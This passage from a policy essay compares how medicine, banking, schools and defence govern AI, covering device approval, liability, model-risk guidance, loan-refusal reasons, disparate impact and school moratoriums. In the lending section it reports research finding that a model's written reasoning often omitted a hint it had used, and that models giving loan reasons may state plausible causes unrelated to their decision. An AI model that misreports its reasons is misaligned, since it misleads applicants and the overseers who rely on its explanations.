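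The two studies are compatible, because Moore and colleagues tested products that anyone could use, while the Therabot team built a chatbot for therapy and supervised it. Illinois bans both kinds. A law that allowed supervised tools with good trial results would fit the evidence better, but someone would have to judge the trials, and the FDA hasn't yet authorised any generative AI device. The cost of approval can also drive more careful products off the market. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that mostly followed scripts, closed its app in 2025, while general chatbots, whose developers claim no medical purpose, remained available. Woebot's founder attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

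### Who answers for an error

When an AI error harms a patient, American law treats the doctor, the hospital and the developer differently. Courts ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and whether the doctor followed or overrode the AI doesn't by itself settle that question. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and for its own if it chose the tool carelessly or never checked it. The developer may be liable for a defective product, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and the developer can argue that the doctor made the final decision.

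A developer's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance doesn't block most claims under state law against a device's maker, but ruled in 2008 that premarket approval does. Developers of nearly all AI devices can therefore still face such claims in principle, though some write contracts that make the hospital bear the cost.

Juries may also push doctors to follow the software. In a study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had caught it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI's warnings even when she thinks they are wrong, which weakens the independent judgement that the FDA's exemption for decision support relies on.

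New European Union liability rules cover products sold from December 9, 2026. They count software as a product and let a court presume that it was defective if the developer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. That should help families find out what went wrong, which is the hardest part of such a case. The developer seems most to blame if the score was poor at every hospital, while the hospital seems most to blame if it set a bad threshold for a score that worked elsewhere. Only records from many hospitals can show which of these happened, so monitoring would help courts as well as regulators.

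### Evidence that would favour approval or monitoring

Researchers could use ECRI's data to find out whether testing before sale or monitoring afterward prevents more harm, by sorting the serious failures by when and where they appeared. A demanding test before sale should have caught a fault that appears within weeks at nearly every hospital, but monitoring is needed to catch one that appears at only a few hospitals or after a year or two. If most failures are of the first kind, the FDA should ask for more outside testing before clearance, even if that delays good products. Researchers could also test monitoring by introducing it at hospitals in random order and comparing how many diagnoses doctors missed with and without it.

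The Swedish trial answered a question that a clearance file would not have answered, and neither would a dashboard, which has no comparison group. The AI system was already on the European market when the trial began, so health services got their most useful evidence after approval, from a randomised experiment. For products that replace part of a clinician's work, a regulator could grant approval for a few years and renew it only if the developer had supported such a trial.

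## Finance: whether holding the bank responsible is enough

The FDA reviews many medical devices before hospitals can buy them, but American bank supervisors approve few of the models that banks use. The main exceptions are some of the models that very large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Otherwise, a bank can build or buy almost any model, and it is responsible for the results even if a supplier wrote the software. Such general rules may partly explain finance's low share of federal AI documents.

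In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders began using a new model that roughly halved the bank's estimate of how much they could lose. An internal investigation later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average. The traders lost about $6 billion, for several reasons besides the model, and in 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million. The bank's shareholders bore most of the cost, so other banks had a strong reason to check their own models. But JPMorgan's own reviewers had approved the model, and the regulators acted only after the losses.

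The incentive is weaker when a model harms somebody other than the bank. If a model rejects applicants who would have repaid, the bank loses only the profit on those loans and may never notice.

### How supervisors expect banks to manage models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The central principle of the guidance, known as SR 11-7, was "effective challenge", which meant that someone with expertise, independence and enough standing to force changes had to criticise each model. Examiners visited banks to check whether this was happening.

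The agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but is much less demanding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

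| Step | 2011 guidance | 2026 revision | Fit with a general-purpose model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Bank lists all its models | A list is common practice | Fairly good, if the bank lists every use as well as the model |
| Independent validation | People with no stake in the model test it, with a review at least once a year | Usually before first use, with no fixed interval afterwards | Poor, because the supplier may withhold the code and training data |
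| Monitoring | Bank compares predictions with outcomes | Much the same | Good for a stable model, poor for one that changes often |
| Board's role | Board sets the framework and keeps the risk within its tolerance | No specific duty for the board | Board can restrict uses but can't control the supplier's updates |

A bank can test a supplier's model on its own old loan files without knowing how the model works internally. Monitoring the model afterwards is harder, because borrowers take time to default. If a bank needs 18 months of repayments to judge a model and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the bank will always be judging a model that is three versions out of date. The bank could pay the supplier to keep one version running, but only for as long as the supplier is willing.

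The revised guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies considered them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI soon. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. A month later, an OCC report suggested that banks might extend generative AI to "material financial decisions", even though methods for validating it were still evolving, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

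On November 4, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. Examiners are to give more weight to what could go wrong and how much a person oversees the system than to how advanced it is. The OCC says a simple agent with the power to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. That seems right, and the hospital alert that can only page a nurse is a similar case. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. For example, a board "may" name the executives accountable for AI, and a bank "may" assess each use before deployment.

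State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, most of them far below the $30 billion mark. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions for examiners in September. But these questions achieve little if examiners can't act on bad answers. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Because supervisors don't approve models beforehand, criticising banks afterwards is their main control, and those policies weaken it.

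### One refusal and two sets of reasons

If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she can act as a check on its model only if she learns why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles her to specific reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that applies the Act. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving her complete application to tell her its decision. It must also give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used and include all the main ones. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons would be unlikely to help.

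In a traditional scoring system, each factor earns points. Suppose the woman scores 180 and needs 200.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 85 | 25 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 60 | 15 | 64 | 19 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 43 | 13 |
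| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 37 | None | 40 | None |
| Total | 180 | 202 | | 232 | |

The commentary lets the lender choose the factors on which she fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who barely passed or for all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, it would cite her debt and short credit history under the first comparison, and her payment history and debt under the second. Both letters would be accurate, but she would learn only from the second that her payment record was a problem.

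A complex model may not assign separate points to each factor. Suppose it estimates a 4% risk of default for a typical applicant, 5% for someone with a new job, 5% for someone with a nearly full credit card, and 14% for someone with both. The lender refuses anyone above 10%. A common way to divide the added risk between the factors uses *Shapley values*, which average each factor's contribution across every possible order of adding them. If the new job comes first, it adds 1 percentage point and the card then adds 9. If the card comes first, it adds 1 and the job adds 9. Each factor therefore gets 5 of the 10 points, and the letter lists both without telling the woman that paying down her card would be enough to get the loan.

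### When a plausible reason isn't the cause

The explanation can be even less accurate if a lender asks a general-purpose model both to assess the applicant and to write the letter. The model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a bank would have to test whether they do in its own use.

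The bank can check a reason for the refusal by changing that factor in the woman's file and running the model again. If she would still be refused with a longer credit history, her short history probably didn't cause the refusal. This check can miss a real reason, because two factors might each be enough for a refusal, and changing only one would then make no difference. The bank also needs the exact version of the model it used for her application. Lenders generally have to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, and a supplier may retire the model before that period ends.

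Federal regulators have withdrawn some of their advice on this. The CFPB withdrew two circulars in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* recounts that one made clear that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, still had to give specific reasons. The other warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. In April 2026, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

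The Act, the regulation's duty to give reasons and the commentary on it all remain in force, so a lender that invents a plausible reason still breaks the rules and cannot use complexity as a defence. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But banks now have to infer from general rules what the CFPB used to state outright.

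A lender can also report its reason for a refusal accurately when the data behind that reason is wrong. Under a separate federal law, a lender that relies on a consumer report must identify the company that supplied it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant refused over her rental history therefore has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. Colorado will require more from January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct mistakes. The EU's AI Act also gives refused applicants a right to an explanation.

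### What studies of lending have found

Someone has to compare many loans to find out whether a lender treats one group worse than another, because even an honest letter to each applicant wouldn't reveal this.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues compared interest rates among American mortgage borrowers who posed roughly the same credit risk to the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take over the risk of default on many mortgages and charge lenders for this mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Risk therefore shouldn't explain a difference in interest rates between borrowers in the same brackets on both measures. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, both on these loans and on government-insured ones, at a total cost of over $450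 million a year. The problem evidently persisted without a loan officer, since online lenders that relied on algorithms had similar gaps to other lenders on the Fannie and Freddie loans, though smaller gaps on some of the insured ones.

Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo came to a different conclusion about insured loans in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021). They also found gaps in interest rates, but differences in discount points, which borrowers pay upfront for a lower rate, offset those gaps. So part of the gap in rates may reflect how people pay for a mortgage rather than how much they pay overall. Neither result shows whether lenders refuse too many people from one group.

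Donald Bowen and colleagues tested general-purpose models on that question in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They varied the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real loan applications to make 6,000, then asked several models whether to approve each one. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants for the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the model to use no bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

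The study is limited because its models date from 2024 or earlier and the researchers told them each applicant's race, which a bank wouldn't normally do. A model might still infer race from a name or address. The effect of one extra instruction supports holding the bank responsible, because the bank writes the instructions and the developer may never see them. But the instruction might stop working when the developer updates the model, so the bank would have to repeat the test after each update.

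### Whether an unequal effect should be unlawful

Everyone in the American debate agrees that a lender can't refuse someone because of her race, but they disagree about whether it can use a neutral rule that happens to exclude far more people of one race. From 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test" for such cases, also known as *disparate impact*. A lender could defend a rule with an unequal effect by showing a legitimate business need, unless it could reasonably have met that need in a way that excluded fewer people.

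Suppose a bank can choose between two models with the same default losses. One approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and the other approves 69% and 58%. Under the effects test, a bank that knowingly kept the first model would have risked legal liability, even if nobody there wanted to exclude Black applicants.

The CFPB removed the disparate-impact test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. It had already stopped using the test when supervising lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). The agency argued that the Supreme Court hasn't allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). Where the Court has allowed them, it relied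 partly on wording about effects, which the CFPB says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks. Supporters of the change also worry that a lender afraid of lawsuits will quietly aim for equal approval rates, which would mean treating applicants differently by race.

The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently supported the test for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mortgage applicants may also be able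 to sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

Which side has the better reading of the Act is a legal question, but the effects test seems much better suited to AI than a search for bad intent. A model can use rent or employment records that closely track race, a danger the Federal Reserve raised in November, according to PYMNTS. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending harm. An examiner who looks only for intent would find nothing wrong with the bank's choice between the two models. The worry about quotas is reasonable, but it supports a generous business defence more than it supports ignoring effects.

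### Many banks relying on the same few models

Even a bank that does everything right can't see how its model's mistakes combine with those of other banks. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they all rely on the same model in the same way, all five will refuse one in ten. Each lender's validation report shows a 10% error rate in both cases, so an examiner reading the reports one at a time would miss the difference.

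The same problem could affect the whole financial system. If many firms' models react to a fall in prices by selling the same bonds, each sale may be prudent, but together they push prices down further and prompt more selling. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described this risk in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), and added that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely, without anyone intending it.

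Firms already have some AI suppliers in common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The survey also found that 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking dependence on shared suppliers and lacked good data. Nobody therefore knows how similar firms' decisions have become.

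*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, gives some reassurance. In it, language models repeated earlier experiments in which people traded an asset. Each trader had a private clue about the asset's value and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people did, although they followed it when told to maximise profit and following was the best strategy. But the traders had different clues, and banks that feed the same public news into the same model might act alike without copying each other.

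### How Britain differs

British supervisors also hold the bank responsible, but they are more specific about who within it is accountable. Under principles that took effect in May 2024, the boards of banks that use their own models to calculate capital must approve a framework for managing model risk. Each bank must also make a named senior manager accountable for that framework. This manager is unlikely to understand a supplier's model any better than her American counterpart does, but she has a personal reason to refuse any model that nobody at the bank can explain.

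Britain has also kept a form of the effects test. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender's neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank choosing between the two models would probably struggle to defend the one that excluded more Black applicants.

British law also gives regulators powers over some of the companies that supply banks. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and the financial regulators can then demand information from it and make it test its resilience. This could include an AI developer, whereas American bank guidance affects developers mostly through the banks that are their customers. In January 2026, however, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any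 suppliers, more than a year after the rules were ready. The committee also asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI.

### What would show that the approach fails

Supervisors could test for shared mistakes by sending the same few thousand invented loan applications to every large lender and comparing the answers. Lenders will always agree about some applicants, such as those with no income, so the useful measure is how often they all refuse applicants whose files resemble those of past borrowers who repaid. If these shared refusals became more common as lenders moved to the same model suppliers, while each lender's error rate stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that examining banks one by one isn't enough. Regulators would then need power over the suppliers, or limits on how much of the market could depend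 on one model.

They could also test the reasons given for refusals by sampling refusal letters and rerunning the model with all the stated factors changed at once. If most of the applicants would still have been refused, the letters don't show people what to fix. If banks often couldn't rerun the model because the supplier had replaced it, the problem would be more fundamental, since a bank can hardly answer for a decision it can't reproduce.

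Responsibility for a model is supposed to make a bank demand repairs or refuse to use it. To check whether this happens, examiners could also record how often banks report faults to a model's developer, how long repairs take, and whether any bank has turned down a popular model because it couldn't validate it. Many such refusals would suggest that the threat of blame works even when banks rent their models. If there were none, either all the models would have to be very good or banks would be accepting risks they can't assess.

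## Education: who decides where no regulator approves the product

When a school buys an AI tutor, no regulator has approved it the way the FDA approves many medical devices before sale, and no examiner questions the school about it the way examiners question banks about their models. Several people have authority over the classroom, and they decide whether pupils use the tutor.

### Who has a say over a classroom tool

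The US federal government mostly stays out of these decisions. In August 2026 the Department of Education told schools that limiting devices was ultimately a local decision, according to K-12 Dive. States have done a little more. Associated Press' *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that at least 37 have official AI guidance that schools can follow. In April, Education Week (2026) counted at least 17 states that had passed or were considering bills to limit digital technology during school hours.

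US school districts make most of the binding decisions. An elected board of seven oversees the Los Angeles schools, while the mayor of New York City appoints a chancellor to run the schools there. Principals choose among the products their district allows, and teachers decide whether to use them in a lesson. Parents can complain to the principal or to a local council. In England, head teachers make more of these choices, and the education ministry publishes standards for AI products but does not approve any.

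Suppliers also make some of these decisions. OpenAI's terms have set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for users under 18, and Anthropic has restricted its consumer chatbot to adults. Suppliers also decide whether a school can turn off the AI features in products the school already uses.

### What schools check before they buy

American law does regulate these purchases, but mainly to protect pupils' data and public money.

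| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act | Schools must let families see their child's records and must limit who else does |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule | Online services need consent before they collect personal data from children under 13 |
| Children's Internet Protection Act | Schools that take certain federal internet subsidies must block obscene material |
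| New York's Education Law 2-d | Suppliers must sign a data agreement, explain what they collect and meet security standards |
| New York City's purchasing rules | Schools and staff may not accept gifts from suppliers, including software that normally costs money |

A company could sell a maths tutor that prints the answer to whatever a pupil types and still comply with every rule in the table, provided it kept its records secure, collected only the data it declared and charged a fair price. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* acknowledges that the city is still building the capacity to judge bias and whether a tool teaches well, though it already reviews every tool for privacy and security before pupils use it. Federal law requires evidence that a programme works when schools spend certain grants on it, mainly those for improving the weakest schools, but it doesn't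 stop anyone from selling an untested product.

Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told the Associated Press that companies should have to show that their products teach effectively, are safe and don't lead to rampant cheating. The case for requiring such proof is stronger for chatbots than for textbooks, because a chatbot can do a pupil's homework, while a bad textbook mostly wastes time. Publishers have never had to prove that a textbook teaches, and schools have managed without that proof.

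### The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York's did the same in January 2023, but by that summer both were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). On September 2, 2026, both announced new restrictions on AI for the school year.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
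|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor he appointed | Senior administrators |
| Pupils barred from generative AI | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade | All grades, on the district's devices |
| High schools | Two 45-minute lessons on AI for everyone, and supervised pilots for up to 50,000 pupils | Barred like the rest |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade work | May use AI |
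| Next step | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A committee advises the board by the end of the school year |

New York exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and makes exceptions for pupils learning English and pupils taking career courses such as computer science. It bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, in every grade.

In the NYC Mayor's Office announcement *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani argues that children need teachers and human connection, and need to struggle with hard problems on their own. The industry group Tech:NYC replies in the same announcement that pupils will need to understand AI at work. It wants high schoolers to have more than an hour a week with career tools, and thinks younger pupils could use AI safely too. Golin objects from the other side that a year is too short to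 evaluate anything.

New York's decision followed a public consultation in the spring, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking for a halt. In Los Angeles, the elected board learned of the moratorium after it was adopted. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. One board member, Kelly Gonez, had thought the old policy still applied, which let pupils aged 13 and over use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship. Another, Nick Melvoin, said the decision "didn't really come from the board".

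Neither member objected to the moratorium, and the board might well have voted for it. The administrators may therefore have made a good decision without clear authority to make it. A vote would have taken a few weeks, and parents who disagreed would have known which board members to vote against.

### Whether a school can enforce a ban

New York City is disabling the AI features in 38 programs that its schools already use, but did not name them when it announced the policy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Officials also admitted they had little hard data on how much AI pupils were using, so the ban's effects will be hard to measure.

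Generative AI is now part of search engines, presentation software and translation tools. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford University, doubts that a school can switch it all off. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summary at the top of Google's search results, but they can hardly avoid reading it. Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a parents' group, calls the claim that bans are futile "a lazy argument". She thinks bans push companies to remove the worst features, and she may be right. Education Week says Google now plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI.

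The larger gap is at home. The Los Angeles ban applies to the district's own devices. The district has no policy yet on what pupils may do when they log in to their school account on their own laptop, though it can track what they do. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. A ban in school removes the AI tutor that a teacher has chosen and can supervise, but leaves the general chatbot that a pupil uses alone at home. It does let teachers see what pupils can do unaided in class, which may be its most useful effect.

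### Estonia's national programme

In September 2025, under a national policy, Estonia began giving about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades access to AI through a foundation that the state runs with private donors. EdSurge's *AI won't replace educators but it is changing how students learn* describes a partnership in which OpenAI supplies a custom platform for upper secondary schools. The education minister wants pupils to write by hand when they start a subject and to use AI later, for feedback and further study. Younger pupils don't get the platform, because the government wants them to build basic knowledge first.

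Estonia and New York both keep AI away from young children, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. They differ mainly over 16-year-olds, who can expect access to an AI platform in Estonia but get access in New York only if they are in certain classes. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as marking exams, will also apply in Estonia.

It is too early to judge the results. Pupils who started in eleventh grade won't take their final exams until spring 2027, and because the launch was nationwide, there are few similar pupils who lack access and could serve as a comparison.

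### Why better practice can mean worse learning

The best-known experiment on this took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a test of two AI tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with nearly 1,000 pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades across about fifty classrooms. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

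The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. In each session, pupils practised problems and then took an exam without help. The first group practised with textbooks and notes. The second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the differences as percentages. They are shown here with the textbook group's score set to 100.

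| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice sessions and worse in the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. For pupils with GPT Tutor, the difference was 0.01, which is practically nothing. Its safeguards prevented the harm, but pupils didn't learn more than they would have from a textbook.

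A practice score measures the pupil and the tool together, while the exam measures the pupil alone. Suppose one pupil works through ten equations by herself and gets six right, while another hands in fifteen correct answers, eleven of them from the chatbot. The second has the better worksheet, but she has practised solving only four equations, compared with the first pupil's ten. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch", yet those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. A school that relies on worksheets or pupils' opinions could therefore believe a harmful tool was working.

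GPT-4 dates from early 2023 and solved only about half of these problems correctly. A current model would get nearly all of them right. That might help, since pupils would copy fewer faulty methods, or it might do more harm, since a chatbot that is nearly always right gives them even less reason to try. The 17% loss probably won't carry over exactly, but pupils would still be tempted to skip the work with a newer model.

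### What the Stanford review found

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of research on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 (about 3%) met their standard for testing cause and effect. The latest update began with 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or close substitutes and 32 were good enough to use. An AI model did the first round of screening, so the team may have missed a few suitable papers.

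The reviewers distinguish between using AI to understand something, which looks better for learning, and using it to produce work, though neither helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI or with ordinary resources, and those who used AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later. In an American middle school trial, an AI tutor improved results on the practised material only when the software made pupils answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

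In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. This result counts against concluding from the Turkish experiment that a good tutor withholds the answer. The reviewers suggest that the quality of the guidance may matter more than whether the tool is a general chatbot or a specialized tutor. Teachers had supplied the guidance in the Turkish experiment.

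Most of the new studies are of college students, and few followed anyone for longer than a few weeks, so New York can learn little from them about how AI affects eight-year-olds. Summaries of the wider literature don't fill this gap. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of studies that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them. Averaging weak studies does not remove their errors if they all err in the same direction.

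Both cities let teachers keep using AI, and the evidence on that is mixed as well. In a trial in England, AI cut the time teachers spent preparing lessons with no detectable loss of quality. In a later trial in Turkey, researchers gave secondary teachers a general AI assistant, and their pupils became less motivated, even though nobody had told the pupils about it. Scores didn't fall overall, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Teachers had mostly used the AI's materials with few changes, so they may have been handing their own work over to it, much as pupils do.

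### Teachers' unions and company money

Teachers' unions are one of the few organised groups that can press for better products. Taitt's *No AI until high school* reports that Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's United Federation of Teachers, called AI "a very dangerous thing" and wants schools to avoid new products until somebody has vetted them. Education Week, which published Klein's article, also reports that Anthropic accepted safeguards that a teachers' union had demanded for Claude for Teachers, and will offer districts stronger contract terms on privacy and safety. Anthropic agreed to these changes without a regulator's involvement.

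The unions also take money from AI companies. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, the national union that Mulgrew's union belongs to, announced an academy to train 400,000 teachers in AI over five years. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million, or about $58 per teacher. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the union is supposed to judge AI products on its members' behalf while the companies pay to familiarise teachers with products they want schools to buy.

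The union replies that AI is coming into classrooms anyway, and that the academy puts teachers in charge of how that happens. Mulgrew's union was a partner in the academy, and the money has evidently not stopped him from speaking out. But it could still influence what teachers learn, because a course that a supplier pays for is more likely to teach ways of using AI in a lesson than to explain when to leave it out. New York's gift rule would stop a school from accepting free software from a supplier, but as worded it applies only to schools and their staff, so a company can still fund their union. The union could answer much of the criticism by publishing the funding contracts and allowing an independent review of the course.

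Unions have their own interests too. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, a commentary on the moratoriums, points out the different treatment of the two groups. A rule that spares teachers paperwork and keeps AI tutors away from pupils suits teachers as employees. It may also be good for pupils, but someone other than the union should check whether it is.

### What a year of study could settle

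Mamdani promised to spend the year studying AI's effects. But the pilots are only in high schools, so they won't produce evidence about the younger pupils the ban covers, and the city describes its own evaluation plan as limited.

If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could learn more at little extra cost by drawing lots and comparing the classes that get a tool with those that don't. To reliably detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the loss in Turkey, a trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 1,600 with the tool and 1,600 without. Assigning whole classes would require more pupils, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do similarly well. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, a trial with classes of 25 would need about 9,300 pupils in each group, nearly six times as many. Testing all five pilot tools would take about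 46,000 pupils with access, just under the city's limit of 50,000. Even then, using some of the tools for 15 or 20 minutes a week may have too small an effect to detect.

Such a trial could show the city whether a tool improves algebra scores, but not how much conversation between pupils is worth giving up for a better score, or whether schools should mainly prepare children for work. Mamdani and Tech:NYC could accept every result in the Stanford review and still disagree about those questions.

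Research can't settle how much choice parents should have, either. New York parents who want their twelve-year-old to use an AI tutor in class can't have one unless an exception applies, while parents in a more permissive district may be unable to keep their child from using one. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor whom Klein interviewed, would rather let schools or communities decide than have one rule for a huge district, since families' views differ so much. That would satisfy more parents, but the majority at a school can still overrule a parent, just as a mayor can. It might also widen the gap between schools, and the Stanford team found little evidence on whether AI reduces or increases educational inequality.

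New York's advisory coalition will include parents, pupils, unions and experts, though organised groups may have more influence there than in a citizens' assembly chosen by lot. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up in September to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium. The pledge gives voters a clearer choice than parents had in Los Angeles, but it also commits signers to a three-year ban regardless of what researchers find in the first year.

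## National security: whether a supplier may limit lawful government use

In 2026 Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but not for every use the department considered lawful. This refusal came from the seller, unlike a school district's decision not to buy an AI tutor it dislikes. The Defense Department responded by shutting Anthropic out of its supply chain.

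### The case for the elected government

People who side with the department argue that whoever makes military policy should answer for the result. Voters can remove a president who starts a disastrous war, Congress can cut off the money, and a court-martial can try a soldier who commits a crime. None of them can remove Anthropic's chief executive, so if he sets conditions on military operations, he is making policy without that accountability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument when he announced the break with Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), he said the future of the armed forces was for the commander-in-chief and the American people to decide, "not unelected tech executives".

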